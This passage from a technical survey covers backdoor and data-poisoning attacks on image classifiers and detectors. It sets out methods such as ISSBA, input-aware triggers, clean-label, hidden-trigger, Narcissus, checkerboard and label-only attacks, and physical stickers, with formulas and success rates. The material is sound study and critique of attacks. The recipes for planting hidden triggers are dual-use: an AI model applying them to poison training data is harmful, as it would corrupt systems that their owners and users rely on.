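An attacker can also train a separate neural network to make a different faint pattern for each image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) introduced a well-known version, usually called ISSBA. It uses an encoder and a decoder, a pair of networks taken from steganography. The encoder hides a short string of text in an image, and the decoder is trained to recover it.

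*GhostEncoder* (2023), which adapts the idea to models trained without labels, describes the process:

1. Train the encoder and decoder together, so that the decoder can recover the string while the encoded image stays as close as possible to the original.
2. Give the trained encoder a clean image and the chosen string. In ISSBA, the string contains information about the target label.
3. The encoder produces a residual, a faint image of the changes needed to hide the string.
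4. Add the residual to the clean image to get the triggered image.

The string can stay the same, but the residual depends on the image, so each triggered image contains a different pattern. The attacker gives these images the target label and puts them in the training set. To do this, the attacker needs access to training images and their labels, as well as a trained encoder. The encoder is also needed to make triggered images later.

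ISSBA's main weakness is that it needs this extra network. Wang and colleagues object that such attacks take a lot of computation and depend on how well the extra network was trained. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (2022) notes that a network hardly learns a trigger that is too slight, which limits how faint the residual can be. The same paper judges that ISSBA performs satisfactorily against several defences.

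### A visible trigger that works on only one image

A sample-specific trigger can be visible. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), Nguyen and Tran use a generator network to make a pattern for each image and apply it through a small mask, with the same formula as for a patch. The patterns are easy to see, and Nguyen and Tran concede that they look unnatural.

Attackers can give each image its own trigger to defeat tools that search for a single trigger. Such a tool computes a pattern that changes the model's answer, then checks whether the pattern works on many clean images. This check fails when each trigger works only on its own image.

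A generator doesn't produce such triggers by default, because the simplest solution is to give every image the same pattern. Nguyen and Tran prevent this by training the generator and the classifier together on three kinds of input:

- About 80% of the time, the classifier sees a clean image with its correct label.
- About 10% of the time, it sees an image with the pattern made for that image, and the label is the target.
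- About 10% of the time, it sees an image with a pattern made for a different image, and the label is the correct one.

A photograph of a cat with the pattern made for it has the label "plane", while the same photograph with a pattern made for a photograph of a dog has the label "cat". To fit both examples, the classifier has to learn whether the pattern matches the image, not just whether a pattern is present.

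The patterns also have to be different enough for this to be possible. For two images x and z, Nguyen and Tran add a diversity loss:

L_div = ‖x − z‖ / ‖g(x) − g(z)‖

The loss divides the difference between two images by the difference between their patterns, so it becomes very large when the generator gives two different images nearly the same pattern.

On CIFAR-10, when this training omitted the mismatched examples, the classifier correctly labelled only about 10% of images carrying another image's trigger, so the triggers worked on almost any image. When it omitted the diversity loss instead, the generator gave every image the same pattern. The classifier then had to give two different labels to the same input, and its accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than chance. With both omitted, training produced an ordinary BadNets backdoor.

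The full attack, which requires control of training, succeeded on 99.3% to 99.8% of triggered images from three datasets in 2020. When an image carried another image's trigger, the classifier still gave the correct label 88.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96.8% on GTSRB. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 94.7%, so the triggers were largely, but not entirely, specific to their own images. The attack has two practical weaknesses: the trigger is visible, and the attacker must have the image before making its pattern, so one printed sticker can't be used everywhere.

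### Where each attack falls

| Attack | What it does to the image | Visibility | Extent | Variation | What the original attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | Replaces pixels | Visible | Local | Same pattern | Training data and labels, or all of training |
| Blended | Mixes in a faint picture | Depends on the blend ratio | Global | Same pattern | Training data and labels |
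| SIG | Adds a wave | Faint but noticeable | Global | Same pattern | Target-class images |
| Refool | Adds a reflection | Visible but natural-looking | Global | Varies, but any selected reflection can go on any image | Target-class images |
| WaNet | Shifts pixels | Hard to see | Global | Same warp, different pixel changes | All of training |
| BppAttack | Reduces colour levels | Very hard to see | Global | Same rule, different pixel changes | All of training |
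| Frequency change | Alters wave coefficients | Depends on strength and frequency | Usually global | Same or different | At least the training data |
| ISSBA | Adds a residual from an encoder | Hard to see | Global | Different pattern for each image | Training data, labels and an encoder |
| Input-aware | Inserts a generated pattern | Visible | Small masked area | Different pattern that works only on its own image | All of training |

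Refool and the input-aware attack both use different triggers on different images, but only the input-aware attack requires the trigger made for that particular image. A defender who copied a Refool reflection onto another photograph would probably activate the backdoor.

### Can people see these triggers?

In the WaNet study, Nguyen and Tran tested whether people could spot triggered images. They made a triggered copy of each of 25 traffic-sign images and asked 40 people, who had first learned how the attack worked, to say which of the 50 images were genuine. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with BppAttack added. The table shows how often people were wrong, counting both clean and triggered images. Random guessing would be wrong about 50% of the time.

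| Trigger | Nguyen and Tran | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Blended | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| SIG | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Refool | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| WaNet | 28.0% | 30.9% |
| BppAttack | – | 49.4% |

SIG was the easiest trigger to spot, even easier than a patch. People also recognised nearly all the blended images, although *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* classes blending as an invisible attack. WaNet was much harder to spot, but people sometimes noticed that a round sign was no longer quite round. They did no better than guessing with BppAttack.

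The two studies agree closely, but in each one the researchers' own attack did best, and both used only 25 small images. The test is also unfair to Refool, because someone told to look for reflections will find them, even though a reviewer who hasn't been told may see nothing odd about one in a photograph.

### Measuring the change to an image

Tests with people are slow, so most papers support a claim of invisibility with a number computed from the original and triggered images. Write δ for the list of pixel changes, x′ − x, and n for the number of values in the image. The common measures are:

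- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(Σδ²). Lower means closer to the original.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value, max |δ|. Lower means closer.
- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE), where MAX is the highest possible pixel value and MSE is the average squared change, Σδ² / n. Higher means closer.
- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows across the two images and averages the results. Identical images score 1.
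- LPIPS feeds both images to a trained neural network and compares its internal responses. Identical images score 0.

Suppose a patch changes 9 pixels of a 32 × 32 greyscale image by 200 levels each, and a faint signal changes all 1,024 pixels by 20 levels. The ℓ2 distance is 600 for the patch and 640 for the signal, which rates the patch as slightly less noticeable. The ℓ∞ distance is 200 for the patch and 20 for the signal, which rates the signal as ten times fainter. PSNR gives the same ranking as ℓ2, because for images of the same size it is the ℓ2 distance on a different scale.

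Tajalli and colleagues found similar disagreements with real triggers. These are some of their measurements on Tiny ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Trigger | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 4.99 | 0.73 | 26.5 | 0.96 | 0.042 |
| Blended | 9.95 | 0.20 | 20.9 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| WaNet | 4.94 | 0.35 | 26.6 | 0.93 | 0.040 |
| BppAttack | 1.04 | 0.02 | 40.6 | 0.99 | 0.0009 |

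BppAttack changes images the least by all five measures, but the ranking of the other attacks depends on the measure. Blended has the second-smallest change by ℓ∞ and the largest by the other four. WaNet and the patch are almost tied on ℓ2, PSNR and LPIPS, but WaNet's change is clearly smaller by ℓ∞ and larger by SSIM.

The SSIM result probably arises because SSIM averages scores from small windows across the image. A patch badly damages the few windows it touches and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas a warp shifts edges slightly all over the image. People notice the damaged area immediately. In the traffic-sign tests, they spotted patches far more reliably than warps, the opposite of the SSIM ranking. The comparison is loose because the images came from different datasets, but it supports the objection by Wang and colleagues that ℓ2, ℓ∞ and SSIM don't match human vision.

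Image size also affects ℓ2 distance. BppAttack's ℓ2 distance rose from 1.04 on Tiny ImageNet to 1.30 on a dataset with larger images, while its PSNR stayed at 40.6. The results further depend on whether the researcher measures training or test images, since some attackers use a stronger trigger at test time. For one variant of the blended attack on CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 distance was 2.63 in training and 4.97 at test time.

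Researchers who claim that a trigger is invisible should therefore report more than one measure of visibility, the image size, and the trigger's strength during both training and use. These details only show how visible the trigger is in the image. Tajalli and colleagues found that triggers with little effect on the image can still leave large traces inside the model.

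## Can a backdoor be planted without wrong labels, or without altered images?

An invisible trigger doesn't help the attacker much if the label is plainly wrong. A reviewer who finds a cat labelled "aeroplane" can throw the image out without noticing the trigger. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* how easy such images are to find. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, and many of those were clearly mislabelled.

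An attacker can keep every label correct by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. This is called a clean-label attack, and SIG and Refool are examples. It suits an attacker who controls images but not their labels, such as someone who buys the web domains that host a dataset.

Patching only correctly labelled images barely works, however, if the patch is an ordinary one. Once a network recognises an aeroplane by its wings and the sky behind it, the loss on that image is close to zero, and learning the trigger would reduce it very little. A mislabelled image produces a large loss until the network learns the trigger. When Turner and colleagues patched 1,250 correctly labelled images, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes. With wrong labels, 75 images were enough for a very effective attack.

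### Making the target images harder to recognise

Turner and colleagues therefore weaken the evidence that competes with the trigger. Before adding the trigger, they alter each target-class image enough that a network has trouble classifying it, but slightly enough that a person still agrees with the label. They tested two ways to alter the images.

One uses adversarial perturbations, the small changes that normally fool a finished model. The attacker takes a separate, already trained classifier with weights θ and looks for the altered image x_adv that gives it the highest loss on the correct label y:

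x_adv = argmax ℓ( f_θ(x′), y ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε

They chose ε = 300 on the 0–255 scale. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so this allows a typical change of about 5 levels per value.

The other way uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to turn lists of numbers into realistic images. The attacker finds the list that best reproduces an image from the target class, such as a frog, and the list that best reproduces an image from another class, such as a horse. The attacker then generates an image 20% of the way from the first list to the second, which shows a slightly horse-like frog.

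Adversarial perturbations worked better than the GAN images, achieving a success rate above 50% for half of the target classes with 75 poisoned images. Turner and colleagues suggest that the GAN images were too blurry. A network can learn to rely on a trigger when an image has few other clear features, yet still ignore the trigger in a sharp photograph. Similarly, a little random noise helped the attack, but a lot of it hurt.

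They also checked whether the network relied on the trigger. During training, its loss on the poisoned images was low, but its loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high. The network had learned to label these images by the trigger rather than by the bird or car in them.

The patch in these tests was easy to see, and the training used no data augmentation. With random crops and flips, a patch in one corner became almost useless, so Turner and colleagues put a faint copy in all four corners. This version needed about 300 images. Using the full-strength patch at test time raised the success rate to nearly 100% wherever the faint patch had succeeded more than 20% of the time.

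The attack assumes the attacker knows the network's architecture and training procedure and has access to similar data from all the classes. It still worked, though less well, when the attacker computed the perturbations from a different kind of network trained on a different dataset.

### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

The trigger is still in the training images in that attack, where a careful reviewer might find it. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, remove it altogether. Their victim downloads a trained network and retrains only its last layer or layers on a new task. The attacker knows the downloaded network and uses it as follows:

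1. Choose a source class and a target class, and paste the secret patch on a source-class image to get s̃.
2. Take an ordinary target-class image, t.
3. Change t gradually into an image z that the network represents in nearly the same way as s̃. That is, minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², where f here gives the values in one of the network's inner layers.
4. Keep every pixel of z within 16 levels of t, so that z still looks like the target class.

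The attacker repeats this for many images, with the patch in random places, and gives the results to the victim with their correct labels. A person sees z as a picture of a dog, but the features the last layer receives from it are almost the same as those from a patched picture of a coffee pot. When the victim trains that layer to classify z as "dog", the layer also learns to classify patched coffee pots as "dog".

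In 2019 tests on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, Saha and colleagues added 100 such images to 800 clean ones from the target class. The patch covered less than 2% of the image. A two-class network trained without the poison correctly classified 98.7% of patched source images. The poisoned network correctly classified 43.7% of them, while its accuracy on clean images was 98.2%. With only two classes, every misclassified source image gets the target label, so the attack success rate was 56.3%. Ordinary poisoning with visible patches and wrong labels did about as well with the same number of images.

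In a 20-class network, the attack succeeded 69.3% of the time for one chosen source class but only 30.7% when the source could be any class. The attack was also weaker when the victim retrained more of the network. In a test that matched an earlier layer, the network classified 50.4% of patched images correctly after the victim retrained the last layer, and 64.6% after retraining the last three.

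A victim who trains the whole network from scratch doesn't use the inner layer that the attacker matched. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *Sleeper Agent* that the hidden-trigger attack is ineffective against such a victim. They match gradients instead, altering target-class images so that training on them changes the weights in nearly the same way as training on patched, mislabelled images would. They report that this works on networks trained from scratch, even when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network.

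### Choosing a pattern that resembles the target class

The attacks so far start with an arbitrary trigger and then go to some trouble to make the network learn it. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, choose the trigger to fit the target class. They look for the pattern δ that, when added to target-class images, makes a network most confident that they belong to that class t:

δ* = argmin Σ ℓ( f_sur(x + δ), t )

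The sum runs over the attacker's target-class images, and no value in δ may exceed 16 levels. The victim's model doesn't exist yet, so the attacker trains a surrogate network, f_sur, first on public images of other things and then briefly on the target class. For an attack on CIFAR-10, the public images came from Tiny ImageNet.

This attack requires much less knowledge than the earlier ones. The attacker needs some examples of the target class and a general idea of the task, but no images from the victim's other classes. A person who contributes photographs of their own face to a recognition system would meet these requirements. The surrogate doesn't need to match the victim's network. Across nine pairings of three architectures, the success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 82% to 100%.

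The table gives attack success rates from the 2022 experiments. "Patch" is a BadNets patch. *Narcissus* made its trigger three times as strong at test time as in training.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Patch, correct labels | Patch, wrong labels | Turner and colleagues | *Narcissus* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 2.6% | 88.1% | 3.2% | 97.4% |
| PubFig (faces) | 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
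| Tiny ImageNet | 50 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 85.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the two patch columns use the same trigger and the same number of images, but the success rate falls from 88.1% to 2.6% when the labels are correct. *Narcissus* also uses correct labels, and its success rate is higher than 88.1%. The low score for the method of Turner and colleagues isn't surprising, since in their own tests even 75 images gave a success rate above 50% for only half of the target classes.

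### A trigger from a formula

*Narcissus* still has to train a surrogate. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, derive a trigger without any training or data. They ask which fixed pattern would make triggered images stand out most from the natural variation among images. They measure this separation as

(α² / 2) δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

where α is the trigger's strength, δ is the pattern and Σ is the covariance of natural images, which records how pixel values vary together. The inverse gives the most weight to changes that natural images rarely show.

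The attacker doesn't know Σ, so Yang and colleagues replace its inverse with a general assumption, that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. They also use the same pattern g in all three colour channels. The quantity to maximise then becomes

λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

Here Σ is an ordinary sum, and λ and β are positive constants. The first sum runs over all pairs of pixels that are next to each other horizontally or vertically, the second runs over all pixels, and each g lies between −1 and 1. The first sum is largest when one pixel in every pair is 1 and the other is −1. The second is largest when every value is 1 or −1. A checkerboard of single pixels achieves both, so the pixel in row u and column v gets

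x′(u, v) = x(u, v) + α(−1)^(u+v)

with the result clipped to the allowed range. At a strength of 10 levels, a uniform grey of 100 becomes alternating pixels of 110 and 90.

The attacker needs target-class images only to add the checkerboard pattern to them. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a strength of 10 levels, the attack succeeded 95.7% of the time. With a single poisoned image, it succeeded 74.4% of the time. Clean networks gave the target label to at most 5.2% of images with the pattern, so it wasn't simply an adversarial patch that fools any network.

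The formula gives the pattern that stands out most under its assumptions, but a network may learn a different pattern better. Yang and colleagues therefore compared several patterns on CIFAR-10 at the same strength and with the same number of images. Random noise succeeded 0.6% of the time, a checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks 33.9% and vertical stripes one pixel wide 84.0%. SIG, whose usual stripes are wider, succeeded 0.4% of the time in the paper's main comparison. Fine alternation between neighbouring pixels seems to matter a lot.

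This also makes the trigger vulnerable to strong blurring of the input, which reduced the success rate to almost zero on CIFAR-10. An attacker who expects blurring can use 2 × 2 blocks and more poisoned images, which brought the rate back to between 51% and 71%. Vision transformers were also harder to attack. A small one trained from scratch gave the target label 35.8% of the time with 20 poisoned images and 53.6% with 100.

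Yang and colleagues also tested *Narcissus* on CIFAR-10 and measured a success rate of 0.5%, or 1.0% with the trigger at 1.5 times its training strength, far below the 97.4% that Zeng and colleagues report. Yang's test used 20 images instead of 25, limited the training pattern to 10 levels instead of 16, and strengthened it less at test time. All three differences make *Narcissus* less likely to succeed, but neither paper shows whether they explain the whole gap.

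### The ceiling on the poisoning rate

An attacker who alters existing images and keeps the labels correct can poison only images from the target class. If that class has N_t of the N training images, the poisoning rate can't exceed N_t / N. With classes of equal size, this limit is one divided by the number of classes. The table also shows how much of this limit the checkerboard attack used. IN-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and CelebA-8 sorts faces into eight classes of unequal size.

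| Dataset | Training images | Images in the target class | Highest possible poisoning rate | Poisoned by *Checkerboard* | Share of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10% | 20 | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 1% | 50 | 10% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% | – | – |
| IN-100 | 129,395 | 1,300 | 1.0% | 520 | 40% |
| CelebA-8 | 162,770 | 46,088 | 28.3% | 20 | 0.04% |

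A comparison of attacks at a 5% poisoning rate therefore can't include a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. A low rate can also be misleading. The IN-100 attack poisoned only 0.4% of the training set, but the attacker had to control 40% of the target class.

The practical limit is lower than the table suggests. When Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of a class, the network relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified every clean image of that class. Zeng and colleagues found that the simpler clean-label attacks had to poison about 70% of the class to exceed 90% success on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on clean images of that class then fell from 94% to around 85%. An attacker can exceed the limit by contributing new images of the target class, but the class would then grow noticeably.

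### Changing only the labels

Some attackers, such as a company that labels images for a customer, can change the labels but not the images. In a clean-image backdoor, the attacker picks a feature that some training images already have, such as a dark background, and gives those images the target label. At test time, the attacker adds that feature to an image of another class.

This tends to lower clean accuracy because the trigger isn't rare. Dark backgrounds are about as common in test images as in training images, whereas a yellow square almost never appears on a stop sign by accident. Suppose the attacker relabels the darkest 1% of non-target images in a dataset with ten equal classes. Of 10,000 ordinary test images, 9,000 belong to non-target classes, and about 90 of those will be as dark as the relabelled images. If the network learns the attacker's rule perfectly, it will mislabel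 all 90, and clean accuracy will fall by 0.9 percentage points. The actual drop can differ because the network may learn a broader or narrower rule. Relabelling more images makes the backdoor easier to learn but lowers clean accuracy further.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* that earlier methods often lost more than 8 points of clean accuracy, averaged over six datasets, to exceed 50% attack success. Averaging over classes can also hide a larger loss in one class. When FLIP, an earlier method, was used to attack a single source class in CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points on average but by 13.3 points in the source class.

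Their own method, GCB, tries to find a feature that a network can learn from very few relabelled images:

1. Train a generator that takes an image and its true label and produces one of two versions of it, depending on a hidden code, c, which is 0 or 1.
2. Train a second network to tell generated images from real ones, which keeps both versions realistic.
3. Train a third network to work out c from the generated image, which forces the two versions to differ clearly.
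4. Use the third network to score the real non-target images by how much they look like the c = 1 version, and give the highest-scoring ones the target label.
5. At test time, use the generator to make the c = 1 version of the image.

On most datasets, the generator ended up using differences in colour. All the networks receive the true label, and the attacker sets c independently of that label. This encourages the generator to vary images within a class without changing the features that identify the class.

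On CIFAR-10, relabelling 0.1% of the non-target images, about 45 of them, gave an attack success rate of 98.5%. On CIFAR-100, relabelling the same share gave 45.9%, and relabelling 0.5% gave 92.1%. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. An annotator who saw only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set could reach a 90.3% success rate. For comparison, Xu and colleagues relabelled the darkest 1% of images and darkened the test images to match, and their attack succeeded 42.9% of the time on CIFAR-10.

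These results support the claim that a well-chosen feature can greatly reduce the loss of clean accuracy. They are less convincing as evidence that the attack would work in practice. The generator needs the true label of each test image, which it was given in the experiments, and it redraws the whole image, so the attacker must control the digital input. Xu and colleagues also suggest that the feature is stronger in the generated test images than in the relabelled training images. If so, GCB benefits, as blended triggers do, from a trigger that is stronger at test time than in training.

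Unlike clean-label attacks, clean-image attacks leave wrong labels that a reviewer can see, such as "aeroplane" on an image of a cat. Xu and colleagues tried CleanLab, a program that flags likely labelling errors from a model's predictions, but it failed to isolate the relabelled images. A person could easily spot these errors by comparing each image with its label, but with 45 wrong labels in 50,000, they would have to check a large part of the dataset to find many of them.

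## Do triggers work as physical objects, or in sound, text and other data?

Several of the attacks described so far, such as warping and colour reduction, require the attacker to edit the digital image before the model receives it. When the image comes from a camera on a car or above a door, the attacker usually can't do that and can only change what is in front of the camera, for example by putting a sticker on a sign or wearing a particular pair of glasses.

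### What changes in front of a camera

A pasted patch can have exactly the same pixels in every image. A real object looks different in each photograph:

- Distance changes its size. A sticker that is 50 pixels wide at 5 metres is 10 pixels wide at 25 metres.
- Angle changes its shape. A flat square seen from 60 degrees to the side looks half as wide as it does from the front.
- Light changes its brightness and colour, and a glossy surface can reflect the sun.
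- Blur, from movement or poor focus, mixes the object's pixels with those around it.
- Occlusion hides part of the object, for instance behind a branch or a hand.

These differences matter because, as Li and colleagues found, a backdoor trained on one fixed trigger becomes much less reliable when the trigger's position or appearance changes. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on an object detector, which finds and labels every object in an image. They trained it with a 50-pixel square in the top-left corner, then resized the square at test time. The attack success rate was 87% at the original size, about 70% at 100 pixels and below 10% at 10 pixels. At those rates, the sticker in the example above would usually trigger the backdoor at 5 metres but mostly fail at 25.

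The trigger's position mattered even more. In another test, the attacker wanted the detector to label every object as a person. An ordinary BadNets patch succeeded 85.2% of the time in the corner used for training. When Liu and colleagues moved it across the whole image, it succeeded only 4.5% of the time on average. This is an extreme case, because the trigger appeared in only one place in the training images.

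### Three stickers on traffic signs

In the stop-sign experiment, Gu and colleagues scaled the sticker to fit each sign but couldn't tilt it to match, because the dataset didn't record the sign's angle. They tested the yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, and trained a separate network for each.

| Sticker | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits | Average clean accuracy |
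|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| None (honestly trained network) | – | 90.0% |

All three stickers worked, and the flower did not lower average clean accuracy. The bomb had the highest success rate but lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Because there was only one network per sticker, differences this small could come from chance in training rather than from the pictures.

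These results are for digital stickers. The only physical evidence is the photograph of one real stop sign with a Post-it note on it. The network's 95% confidence in that single answer does not measure how often the attack works. If the note fooled the network on only half of all signs, a single test would still succeed half the time. Even a 5% success rate would be barely compatible with one success in one attempt, by the usual statistical standard.

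The test also has no control, since Gu and colleagues don't report how a network trained on clean data classified the photograph. Such a network misread about 19% of stop signs that had the digital yellow square.

### Everyday objects in face recognition

Chen and colleagues tested real glasses on five people, with mixed results. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran a larger study in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They used a phone to photograph ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, wearing each of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The dataset has 3,205 photographs, 535 of them without a trigger.

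The attacker could add mislabelled photographs but didn't control training. Wenger and colleagues took three networks already trained on faces and retrained the last two layers of each to recognise the ten volunteers. They repeated each attack with every volunteer as the target and averaged the results. In the table, poisoned photographs make up 25% of the training set, and each cell gives the attack success rate, then the clean accuracy. Without a backdoor, clean accuracy was 99% to 100%.

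| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% / 98% | 98% / 90% | 96% / 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 94% / 99% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% / 99% | 99% / 90% | 95% / 92% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% / 99% | 99% / 90% | 95% / 93% |
| White tape | 98% / 98% | 95% / 97% | 81% / 94% |
| Bandana | 98% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 98% / 94% |
| Earrings | 69% / 92% | 58% / 89% | 85% / 63% |

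Six of the seven objects worked well as triggers on nearly every network. Wenger and colleagues describe the effect on clean accuracy as negligible, which is true only for VGG16. The other two networks each lost about 10 percentage points with the dot stickers, enough for a careful buyer to notice.

The earrings failed on all three networks. On DenseNet they reached an 85% success rate, but only by ruining the model, whose clean accuracy fell to 63%. The tattoos were about as small and worked, so size doesn't explain the failure. Wenger and colleagues edited the earrings into different positions and trained new networks for each position. The success rate fell as the earrings moved away from the centre of the face. With VGG16, earrings succeeded 99% of the time on the face and 69% off it. Moving a bandana off the face lowered its success rate from 98% to 72%, and moving sunglasses off the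 face lowered theirs from 99% to 81%.

Maps of the image areas that most affected the network's output showed that it relied on facial features, even when the earrings were present. This seems a good explanation for these networks, which had been trained on faces before the attack and kept most of their layers unchanged. A network trained from scratch on poisoned photographs might learn to use the ears too, but the study doesn't test this.

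Wenger and colleagues tested whether physical triggers still work in poor-quality images by applying blur, JPEG compression and random noise to the test photographs, without changing the training data. The sunglasses and the bandana kept working even when image quality was poor enough to reduce clean accuracy. For some smaller objects, the attack success rate fell along with clean accuracy.

They also tested weaker attackers. In one experiment, the dataset contained the ten volunteers and 65 other people, one of whom was the target, and a quarter of the attacker's own photographs were poisoned. The sunglasses still succeeded 100% of the time and the bandana 98%, but the dot stickers fell to 85% and the white tape to 68%. In another experiment, the attacker pasted pictures of sunglasses or a bandana onto ordinary photographs instead of asking anyone to wear them. Real sunglasses and bandanas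 then activated the backdoor about as well as pasted ones. This makes the attack much easier to prepare, since the attacker needs only an image editor.

The main weakness of Wenger and colleagues' study is that the same ten people appear in the training and test photographs. They split the triggered photographs at random, so the training data usually included each test person wearing the same object. Chen and colleagues kept the test person's face out of the training data and got less consistent results. The high success rates in the table may therefore not apply to someone who puts on the sunglasses but is not in the training photographs.

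The attack also needed a large share of the training data to be poisoned. Wenger and colleagues estimate that 15% to 25% is enough for a reliable backdoor. Their training set had only about 430 clean photographs, so 25% means roughly 140 poisoned ones, a modest number to collect. The earlier evidence on counts and shares suggests that this number is a better guide than the percentage to how much poisoned data an attack needs. In a smaller test with nine classes of objects and a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger, both the success rate and clean accuracy exceeded 90% once 10% of the data was poisoned.

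### Physical tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks try to prepare the network for the changes a camera introduces. Liu and colleagues photographed a mug from many angles, then pasted the pictures into training images at random sizes and positions. Across six attack goals, the attack succeeded 94.2% of the time with the mug in the default corner and 91.4% on average across the whole image. With an ordinary patch, the figures were 94.4% and 20.5%. Varying the trigger in training helps, but the attacker poisoned 30% to 70% of the images and controlled the training. The test images also contained pasted mugs rather than real ones, so the results provide little evidence about how the attack performs when the lighting changes or the mug is partly hidden.

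Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FIGhost*, painted a heart on traffic signs in fluorescent ink, which is invisible until someone shines an ultraviolet lamp on it. The attacker can prepare the sign in advance and switch the trigger on from a distance. Its appearance depends on daylight, the distance to the camera and the strength of the lamp, and photographing every combination would take too long. Yuan and colleagues instead photographed some of them and used video-interpolation software to generate the steps in between. They then pasted these hearts onto pictures of signs, choosing a size that would fit on any common shape of sign. For a sign h pixels high and w wide, the side of the heart's bounding square is

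s = hw / (4h + 2w)

On a sign 60 pixels high and wide, the square is 10 pixels across and covers less than 3% of the sign's bounding box. Signs appear this small when a car is still some distance away, so the trigger that reaches the network may be tiny. Yuan and colleagues report that the attack works on real signs and continues to work when the environment changes.

*BadCLIP++* and *CIS-BA* suggest that the design of a physical trigger affects how well it works. *BadCLIP++* (2026) tested photographs of real stickers, some of them rotated, bent or partly covered, on models that match images with text. The BadNets sticker became much less effective when the camera angle changed or the object wasn't centred, while the paper's own trigger was less affected. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses the spatial relationship between objects in a scene as the trigger, so no single pattern has to stay legible. On four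 videos with a range of real disturbances, the attack changed or removed the detector's labels nearly 100% of the time. On two more videos, with extreme angles and longer distances, the success rate was about 5% lower. Six videos are a small test, and in both papers the best results came from the paper's own method.

Physical triggers can also work on models that output a number instead of a label. *SecureGaze* (2025) describes a backdoored model that estimates where a person is looking. White tape on the face makes the model report a direction chosen by the attacker. Across four sets of measurements, the average distance between the model's output and that direction was 1.0 to 1.7 with the tape and 9.8 to 18.9 without it.

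### Features that already occur in the scene

A semantic trigger is a feature that occurs naturally in some inputs, such as a colour, an object or a kind of background. Abbasi and colleagues include natural attributes and accessories, such as glasses, in this category. *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gave the best-known examples, using CIFAR-10 images of green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of a vertically striped wall. The attacker trained the model to classify these cars as birds but still recognise other cars correctly.

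An attacker can use this trigger without editing an image, either by waiting for a green car to pass or by choosing an existing photograph of one. The definition of a backdoor still applies, but G(x), the function that adds a trigger to an input, is no longer the most natural way to write it. Gu and colleagues instead use a function P(x), which equals 1 if the input has the secret property and 0 if it doesn't, so their definition covers a pasted square and a green car equally well.

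Because a semantic trigger is ordinary content, it helps the attacker by not looking out of place, but innocent people can also set it off. Suppose a backdoored face-recognition system identifies anyone in sunglasses as the head of security. If 3% of visitors wear sunglasses, 300 out of 10,000 would activate the backdoor by accident, and someone would probably investigate.

As with the dark images in clean-image attacks, a common trigger lowers clean accuracy, but only if the test photographs contain it. If they are all passport-style portraits without sunglasses, accuracy doesn't fall, and the errors appear only when the system is used at the door. A semantic backdoor can therefore pass validation if the test set lacks its trigger, even if that trigger is common in everyday life.

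An attacker can reduce accidental activations by restricting the backdoor to a single source class, as with the green cars, so that a green lorry has no effect. The attacker can also require two features together. If 1 visitor in 50 wears a bandana and 1 in 200 wears a certain badge, and the two are unrelated, only 1 in 10,000 wears both. The attacker would then need correctly labelled training photographs of people wearing just the bandana or just the badge, or the network could learn to respond to either one. The fluorescent ink also makes accidental activations unlikely, because almost nobody shines an ultraviolet lamp on a road sign by chance.

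The attacker can also choose one particular object, such as a specific mug, instead of a whole category. Liu and colleagues trained their detector on a dataset in which "cup" is one of the 80 classes. When the attack's goal was to label everything as a person, the detector's accuracy on clean images fell by only about 2 points on the usual measure, so ordinary cups can't have been activating the backdoor very often. A direct test would show the model many similar mugs and count how many activate the backdoor.

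### Text

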